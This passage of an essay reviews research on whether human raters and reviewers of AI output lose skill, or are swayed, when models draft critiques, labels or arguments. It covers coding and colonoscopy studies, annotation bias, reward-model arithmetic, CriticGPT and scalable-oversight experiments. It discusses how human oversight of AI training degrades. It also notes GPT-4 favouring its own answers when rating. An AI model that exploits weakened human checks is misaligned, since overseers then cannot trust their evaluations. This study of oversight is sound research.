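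Withholding answers doesn't always work better, though. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access produced a smaller, non-significant gain. The effect may depend largely on what students ask for, and those in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues overwhelmingly asked for answers.

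A rater who reads a chatbot's draft critique learns of a specific error in an answer, such as a false date, and also sees how to describe an error clearly and explain why it matters. Raters who read hundreds of good drafts could plausibly get better at writing critiques without getting better at finding errors themselves.

### Programmers learning a new library

Reading code and finding bugs are much closer to oversight than rewriting letters is. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested these skills in software developers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic's account of the research, the 52 developers were mostly junior and used Python regularly, but did not know Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone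 then took a quiz without AI.

Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the task. The gap in quiz scores is 0.74 standard deviations, but because the sample was so small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The quiz focused on the skills people need to check AI-written code: debugging (finding an error and its cause), reading code, and understanding the concepts behind the library. It gave less weight to writing code, because Anthropic expects remembering the exact form of commands to matter less as AI does more of the work. Shen and Tamkin found that AI use impaired all three skills, and the gap was largest for debugging. Developers without AI made more errors while they worked and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to debug.

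The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How developers used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
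| Started with questions, then gradually handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The top score comes from only two people, so it means very little. The next two groups only matched the developers who had no AI. Asking for explanations may therefore prevent a loss, but these results show hardly any sign of a gain. The developers who had the AI find their errors, the closest equivalent to having a chatbot write a critique, scored lowest. But developers who understood Trio least would also have needed the most help with debugging, so the AI may not have caused their low scores.

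People can also fail to understand code they have just produced with AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students who used the agent built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features with only the snippet chatbot to help, most of the agent group's advantage disappeared.

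Some of those questions tested memory, such as which functions the code contained, and a reviewer could look that up. The agent's users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting how the game would behave if some of the code changed, which is probably the most useful of the four for a reviewer. That exception is a little hard to reconcile with the large debugging gap that Shen and Tamkin found.

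The wider research on learning to program is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies and finds an average effect of 0.14 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Some of those studies let students keep the AI during the test, so the average is weak evidence about unaided skill. In an earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practised with a code generator were tested without it a week later and did at least as well as beginners who had never used one.

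### Doctors who already had the skill

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes most of the apparent disagreement about AI and skills to confusing using a skill with acquiring one. Junior developers may fail to learn a skill, while an expert reviewer could lose one they already have.

The evidence on experts comes mainly from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on certain days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The share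 of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. This could explain why the patients in the two periods differed, and busier doctors may have missed more. The two centres with the highest detection rates before the AI arrived had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates were partly luck.

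With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' unaided detection, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

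Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore wear off after people stop using AI, which would suggest a lapse in attention more than lost skill. But the AI never improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection, so they may have relied on it too little for it to weaken their skills. The Norwegian trial was also too small to settle the matter, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall in detection to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall.

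There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

All of these studies measure whether people notice faults, not whether they can explain them. The experiment by Su and colleagues tentatively suggested that writing helps people name faults more than spot them. If that is right, a reviewer could keep noticing that something is wrong while getting worse at explaining what it is, and detection rates would not show the decline.

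### Judgment as a stock

Fourie has an equation that separates losing a skill from missing the practice that would have maintained it. He treats judgment as a stock, rather like water in a leaky tank that practice refills:

$$J_{t+1}=(1-\delta)J_t+L\bigl(g(d_R),\,r(d),\,v(d),\,f(d);\,J_t\bigr)$$

- $J_t$ is a person's judgment now, and $J_{t+1}$ is their judgment one period later.
- $\delta$ is the share of judgment that fades each period.
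- $L$ is the judgment they gain from practice, which also depends on how much they already have.
- $g$ is generation, or turning a vague idea into explicit words. The other kinds of practice are revision ($r$), verification against sources and data ($v$) and feedback from other people ($f$).
- $d_R$ is the share of the work of first putting the problem into words that the person hands to a model. $d_L$, the share of sentence-writing they hand over, is part of $d$, which stands for both shares together.

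Generation depends only on $d_R$, so the equation predicts that raters who work out the fault themselves and let a chatbot write the sentence can keep practising generation. Fourie says the choice of these four inputs is a modelling decision and that no one has estimated it.

Suppose a rater has 100 units of judgment and loses 10% each month. The values are invented, and the example treats the gains from practice as simply adding up, which Fourie does not assume. A month of unaided work adds 4 units from generation, 2 from revision, 3 from verification and 1 from feedback. These 10 units replace the 10 lost, so the rater stays at 100.

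The rater then starts asking a chatbot for a critique before forming a view. Generation now adds nothing, revision adds 1 unit, verification adds 2 and feedback still adds 1. The rater has 0.9 × 100 + 4 = 94 units after a month and about 57 after a year. A rater who writes a rough line first and has the chatbot fix only the English could keep all four gains and stay at 100.

The outcome depends heavily on how fast judgment fades. If the rater lost only 1% a month and every gain were a tenth as large, the same switch to chatbot drafts would leave the rater with about 93 units after a year. No experiment has measured how fast the skill of critique fades. Measuring it would require testing people months later, without the AI, on what *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) calls "delayed unaided judgment".

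Fourie also weighs the quality of the text a person produces today, $Q_t$, against their future judgment, $J_{t+1}$. He adds them as $Q_t + \omega J_{t+1}$, where $\omega$ is how much someone values a unit of future judgment. In the example, the first month of chatbot drafts lowers future judgment by 6 units. If the drafts raise the quality of that month's critiques by 3 units, they are worth using only if $\omega$ is below 0.5. A company that hires raters for a single month may have little reason to value their future judgment, but one that will depend on the same expert reviewers for years has strong reason to.

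## Raters who work with model suggestions

Even raters who have lost no skill can produce worse data if a model's suggestion sways them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this kind of influence in over 7,000 annotations by 410 crowd workers.

Most of the workers read excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family, came up. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

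People who saw suggestions took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for people who worked unaided. They also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. They felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but did about as well as the unaided group on questions that checked their understanding. Those questions had near-unanimous answers, so only a severe lapse would have shown up.

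The labels changed much more. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All five | 8% | 28% to 38% |

This made GPT-4 look far more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A company that tests a model against labels people made with that model's help will overestimate its accuracy.

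It is less clear that the labels got worse. Unaided workers often disagreed, and one theme out of 20 is easy to overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, reports that a model caught examples people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Some of the extra labels in New York may be corrections of this kind. Schroeder and colleagues used the unaided majority as their standard, so their experiment can't separate corrections from deference to the model.

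It also shows only immediate influence, not a loss of skill, because the workers spent about 35 minutes on the task and nobody tested them afterwards without suggestions. Such a test would also need reliable expert labels, because workers whose labels still resembled GPT-4's might just have learned to read the themes as GPT-4 does.

### When the suggestion comes with reasons

When a chatbot drafts a rationale, it supplies an argument as well as a verdict. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings to see how such arguments affect people's judgment. Crowd workers rated the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was a bedroom, and the argument against it, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, was that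 people in many households share bedrooms.

Half the questions were about social situations and half were about general knowledge. The table gives average ratings.

| Answer | No argument | Argument for it | Argument against it | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, right | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
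| General, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered theirs by more than a point. Oddly, arguments for right answers also lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read in a model's argument that an obvious answer is "plausible" conclude that it is only plausible.

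Right answers initially led wrong ones by nearly two points. The lead fell to about one point when each answer came with an argument in its favour. Showing both arguments didn't restore the lead, which is some evidence that a chatbot's argument for one side won't cancel out its argument for the other.

The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, which weakens the comparison. People also saw one answer at a time and hadn't formed a view before reading the argument. Right answers still scored higher on average, so a rater comparing two answers side by side would probably judge most easy cases correctly, and the harm would be in close cases.

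Some annotation projects already try to limit this influence. *WhoSaidIt* shows people the model's labels only after they have chosen their own. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for historical documents that shows people two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion. The results from showing people both arguments suggest that the *WhoSaidIt* approach is safer, at least where the outputs come with persuasive reasons.

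### Where people's writing enters training

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Other contractors write the example answers that models learn from. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese news article from 凤凰网, describes a project at the data company Mercor. Hundreds of people made up questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours.

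Sometimes the critique itself becomes training text. For the *HelpSteer3* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback on about 82,000 answers and trained a model to imitate it. Other people then edited some of the answers using the feedback, and a second model learned from the edits. If a rater had pasted in a chatbot's critique, the first model would have learned to write like the chatbot.

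Models increasingly write rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, divide rubrics into those written by experts, by models or by both together. *RUBAS* (2026) compares rubrics by three models with a version that people had revised, and finds GPT-5.1's close enough to that version to use at scale. The human-revised version was generally stricter, apparently because people had tightened criteria that were too vague or too easy to meet. An overseer who accepts a model's rubric without revising it would leave such criteria in place.

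*Writer-R1* (2026) had models improve their writing using different rubrics. For one version of DeepSeek, a rubric from a small model led to a score of 0.864, compared with 0.838 for a rubric curated by people. For another model, the human rubric worked better. An automated critic gave the scores, so this is weak evidence about what human readers would prefer.

AI feedback has sometimes replaced human raters entirely. Wang and colleagues describe two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 did all the rating. Its ratings were better than careless human ones, but GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers. Models also usually do the scoring when developers train on rubrics. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that training on human preferences is now only one of several stages. Another is training on problems, such as mathematics, where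 a program can check the answer.

### How a biased grade becomes a reward

Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

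The probability that a rater chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

Suppose that in thousands of similar pairs, A is short and accurate, while B is longer and contains a false date. Careful raters choose A a share $p$ of the time. A share $s$ of the ratings comes from somewhere else, and that source chooses A a share $m$ of the time. The reward model then sees A win a share $q$ of the comparisons, and learns the score difference that fits:

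$$q=(1-s)p+sm,\qquad r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If careful raters do all the rating and choose A 70% of the time, A leads by 0.85 points. If 30% of the ratings are guesses instead, so that $m$ is one half, A wins 64% of the time and its lead shrinks to 0.58 points. Liu, Wang and colleagues model careless raters this way, and cite work that found noise above 20% in many datasets.

If that 30% instead comes from people who copy a chatbot that always picks B, $m$ is zero, so A wins only 49% of the time and trails B by 0.04 points. Guessing weakens the reward for accuracy, but copying the chatbot turns it into a slight penalty, and the model in training will learn to write more answers like B.

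The rater's rationale does not appear in these equations, so a rationale written by a chatbot can distort the reward only by changing the grade or by persuading a reviewer to keep a bad grade. If the rater grades first and then has a chatbot write the explanation, $q$ does not change.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is plausible for scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out, but less plausible for mistakes that all favour the same kind of answer.

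### Five raters with one opinion

Companies ask several people to rate each item because they hope that most of them will be right. Suppose five raters work independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+5(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5\approx0.84$$

If all five adopt the verdict of one chatbot that is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Each person is as accurate as before, but four of the five verdicts no longer add any information.

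The table also includes a middle case, in which each rater copies the chatbot on a random half of the items.

| How the raters work | Majority is right | All five agree | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| Copying half the time | 75% | 35% | 90% |
| Always copying | 70% | 100% | 70% |

As raters copy more of the model's suggestions, they agree with each other more, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that the labels are correct. A company that measured only agreement would think its data was improving. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance.

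Nvidia's rule of keeping only the three grades that agreed most closely could make this worse. If three of five raters had copied a chatbot's mistake and two had spotted it, the rule would have thrown out the two correct grades.

The example slightly understates the case for copying the chatbot. Real raters aren't fully independent, since a convincing falsehood can fool all of them, so 84% is optimistic. And if the chatbot were right 90% of the time, as today's best models may well be on ordinary questions, copying it would beat the independent majority. But a company could then get the same grades from the chatbot without paying raters. It needs raters for the cases the chatbot gets wrong, and raters who copy the chatbot repeat its mistakes. They would also agree unanimously whether the chatbot was right 70% or 90% of the time, so the company would need items with known answers to measure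 its accuracy.

### Letting raters consult a model

Some developers let raters use chatbots. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how people rated pairs of answers for the AI company Skywork. The raters saw model-written notes on what a good answer to each question would need. They could ask chatbots for help but could not rely on them completely, and remained responsible for the final judgment. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code.

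The researchers tested parts of this process by having the same people rate three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then training a reward model on each set.

| What raters had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new ratings | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Model-written notes as well | 72.1 |
| Notes, search engines, chatbots and the full rules | 74.2 |

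Having models alone select the data raised the score by just 0.1 in a related test. The table is the best evidence here that raters can do better with AI help, and it counts against a blanket ban. But the three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points even with no change in how people rated them, so unaided rating may have produced no gain. The largest gain came from adding several things at once, and search engines and stricter rules may have caused most of it. Asking a tool to look up a date or run code is also very different from asking it which answer is better.

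The benchmarks may also overstate the quality of AI-assisted ratings. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 supplied some of the correct answers in RewardBench, one of the seven benchmarks Skywork used. Ratings that resemble a model's could score well on it for the same reason GPT-4 did well in Schroeder's experiment.

People worked only on the first stage. In the second, models and reward models sorted through tens of millions more pairs without human raters, though still guided by examples that people had checked earlier.

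### AI use that raters don't declare

The best-known estimate of secret AI use is old. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used a model for a summarising task. Chatbots summarise well, so the figure was never a good guide to other work.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for admitting they used AI or repeatedly copying and pasting text, but could not confirm that those they suspected had used AI. Many Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have belonged to an organised operation.

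The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records of 712,930 completed tasks. Sixty-eight percent of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with at least one task, but they had done so in only 1% of tasks. Surveys of whether people have ever used AI can therefore make the problem look much bigger than it is.

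At that rate, the damage to a reward model would be small. In the earlier example, if 1% of ratings came from a chatbot that always preferred B, A's lead would fall only from 0.85 to 0.81 points.

AI use could easily be more common in rating work, though. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in tasks that took longer and paid more, and they studied research tasks, not work for AI companies. They also measured only ChatGPT use, while most of the workers used other AI services as well. On the other hand, their participants used ChatGPT every week, which probably raised the figure.

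5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted tasks. A few heavy users could therefore badly damage a small specialist dataset, but removing them would solve most of the problem. Finding them is harder, because more than half of the assisted tasks involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which contain no prose that might look suspicious. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 submissions for which the ChatGPT history showed an explicit ban on AI and a payment decision existed. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed model-written answers, and about six of them had kept some without treating them differently.

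The evidence on expert contractors is only anecdotal. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, two of whom knew of contractors who had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". Mercor says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. These accounts don't show how common the practice is, because nobody knows how many contractors use AI without being caught.

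Raters can be careless without AI too. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

### Raters who work in a second language

According to an internal document that Cox obtained, people who review other contractors' work for OpenAI may not use AI to write feedback, and the ban covers Grammarly and AI translation.

Yet Fourie's argument for helping second-language writers with their wording applies to many raters. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues recruited over 7,000 people from more than 80 countries, who all had to write in English without a chatbot, even about answers in other languages. Feedback on the multilingual answers averaged 339 characters, compared with 438 across the whole dataset. The researchers think the multilingual questions were simpler and left less to say, but having to explain a Korean answer in English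 may also have made people write less.

Suppose a Korean rater notices that an answer addresses an elderly customer too casually. They could name the verb ending that causes the problem and give the right one in Korean, but in English they might write only that the tone is bad. A reviewer can't check that comment and may take it for carelessness. If a chatbot translated the Korean note, the grade would stay the same and the reason would be much easier to verify. The rater would still have found the fault and put it into words.

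Some workers do seem to use AI in this limited way. Xu and Malkin cite interviews in which 17 participants in online studies said they used models to polish their answers rather than write them. But people may describe their own conduct too favorably, and Xu and Malkin point out that whoever receives the text can't tell whether a model polished it or made it up. Even an honest rater may not notice that a translation has made a mild complaint sound severe.

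The benefit for second-language raters has not been tested, but testing it would be easy. Raters could grade the answers and write a note in their own language before using a translation tool, and the company could save both versions. Someone who reads both languages could then check a sample for changes in meaning. Reviewers who saw only the English could judge whether the translated notes were easier to verify than notes the same raters wrote directly in English.

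## Model-written critiques that help people find errors

A rater who notes a fault in Korean and has a chatbot translate the note has still found the fault. OpenAI has tried the reverse, where a model finds the fault and a person decides whether it is real. If that works well, raters would only need to recognise a good critique, so it may not matter much whether they can still write one.

### Planted flaws in summaries

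In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise short summaries. In one example, the story mentions "Minecraft Steve", but the summary describes the setting only as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

Labellers then listed as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any with a click. A third of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide, so the researchers knew what a good critic should find.

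Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, about the same as the 73% for unaided ones, so labellers weren't simply adopting whatever the model suggested. The help also lowered the average rating of summaries the model had written itself, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

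Labellers who saw the model's critiques edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unaided labellers found, and their total was about 50% larger than the unaided labellers' total, so they seem to have written only about half as many of their own as unaided labellers did. This doesn't necessarily mean they looked less hard, because the model had already listed some of the flaws they would have found. In 2022, people still wrote more helpful critiques than the model did.

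### CriticGPT

Two years later this was no longer true of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise programs. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to make sure an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. In one illustration, a function that should create several separate lists is altered to create several references to the same list, so editing one changes them all.

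Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. Contractors comparing the critiques without knowing who wrote them preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For ChatGPT's own bugs, the paper reports that they preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives 63% as the rate of preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

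In a third arrangement, contractors began with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could change it.

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor starting from CriticGPT's critique | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

The contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments, but less often added their own. They removed some of the invented bugs but found little that CriticGPT had missed. OpenAI reports that other trainers preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided contractors more than 60% of the time.

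McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Still, it found real errors that a human rater had missed in a set of mostly non-coding tasks.

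Experienced, paid reviewers spent most of an hour on each task and did worse than a model from 2024, which is strong evidence against worrying too much about AI drafting. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the reviewers made fewer comments, followed by their gaps in knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. A reviewer who writes three comments where a model would write six could easily do better by starting from the model's list.

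### From the laboratory to daily use

OpenAI says CriticGPT, which handled only short pieces of code, wasn't suitable for practical use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that can read a whole codebase and run programs. The successor reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's own code, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. That rate roughly indicates how useful the comments are, but not how accurate they are, since a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

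Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to show a comment only if its expected value is positive:

$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}>0$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the harm the bug does if nobody fixes it, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the effort of having a person verify the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further harm a wrong comment does. Suppose an unfixed bug would waste ten hours and a false alarm would waste one hour beyond the time spent checking. If a programmer can check the comment in an hour, the comment is worth showing when it has more than an 18% chance of being right. If a less skilled programmer needs four hours, the threshold rises to 45%. So people who are worse at checking benefit less from the same critic, and a critic designed for them has to leave out more real bugs.

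Checking can be slow even for experts. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz recalled that she once thought a comment on her own code was wrong and took an hour to discover that it was right. Raters nearly always judge comments on code they didn't write and don't maintain, and she said that even the experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the reviewer struggled to do this.

More recent work suggests that models can criticise things other than code. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) compared critiques of planned behavioural experiments, which four of the paper's authors rated for importance and validity. The system's critiques averaged 2.44, on a scale where 3 marked a very good critique, and human ones averaged 1.53. Models still make wrong critiques, though. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked an open-weight model's critiques of AI agents' work. They judged 58% of the critiques from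 the model, GPT-OSS-120B, to be correct on simulated shop tasks and 60% on data analysis. The best current models would presumably do better, but a person who accepts every critique will still sometimes penalise good work.

### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, using five sets of exam questions and 32 graduates, most of them full-time annotators. At one stage, participants compared two other people's answers and gave their own. At the next, participants saw the same kind of material plus two written comparisons, and judged the comparisons.

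Accuracy was about 2 to 8 percentage points higher at the second stage, and people finished faster on four of the five exams despite having more to read. However, they could also draw on more people's work. When Wen and colleagues pooled several first-stage judgments to roughly equalize total effort, the advantage shrank to between zero and four points. On harder mathematics questions, where an AI wrote the answers and critiques, people's accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 70.3% when they saw critiques from the larger of two models. Judging a critique is probably a bit easier than judging an answer, but the difference is too small to make up for not understanding the subject.

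### When the model is usually right

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports two studies in which people judged a model they knew was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 crowd workers each got four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed the answers, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model every time.

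Some arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose the model is right with probability $m$, and a judge rejects a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. With two options, the judge's accuracy is

$$m(1-a)+(1-m)b$$

which is higher than $m$ only if

$$\frac{b}{a}>\frac{m}{1-m}$$

If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge raises accuracy only by being more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The crowd workers ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, or 38%, and their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. They could partly tell wrong answers from right ones, but they were only about twice as likely to reject the wrong ones, which wasn't enough. The ratio must exceed nine for a model that is right 90% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the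 time. A judge whose skill stays the same will therefore lower accuracy once the model is good enough.

A judge's value depends on more than accuracy. A judge who catches 38% of a model's errors is well worth having if the errors are dangerous and rejecting a good answer only means checking it again.

Half of the crowd workers also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. This made no significant difference overall, but the workers who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. The finding is encouraging but exploratory. In the earlier experiment by Palta and colleagues, giving arguments for both sides did not restore the lead that right answers had when people saw no arguments.

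People in the second study had much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions in similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of points that GPT-4 suggested checking. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help, so better suggestions might have worked.

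People became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the group offered $15 for every correct answer. The researchers suspect that people took each claim they confirmed as support for the conclusion. For example, someone who confirms that a cited statute exists may become more confident in a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

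A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 58% and 50%. Ten people are too few to show much, but this wider spread is what one would expect if seeing a model's answer moves both good and bad judges towards the model's accuracy.

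The researchers also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well overall mainly by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. This explanation isn't certain, because harder questions could also lead to longer conversations. If it is right, the benefit will shrink as models come to know nearly everything people know.

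### Evidence without a verdict

One partial solution is to rely on human judgments only where an AI fact-checker is least confident. In Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's judgments for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

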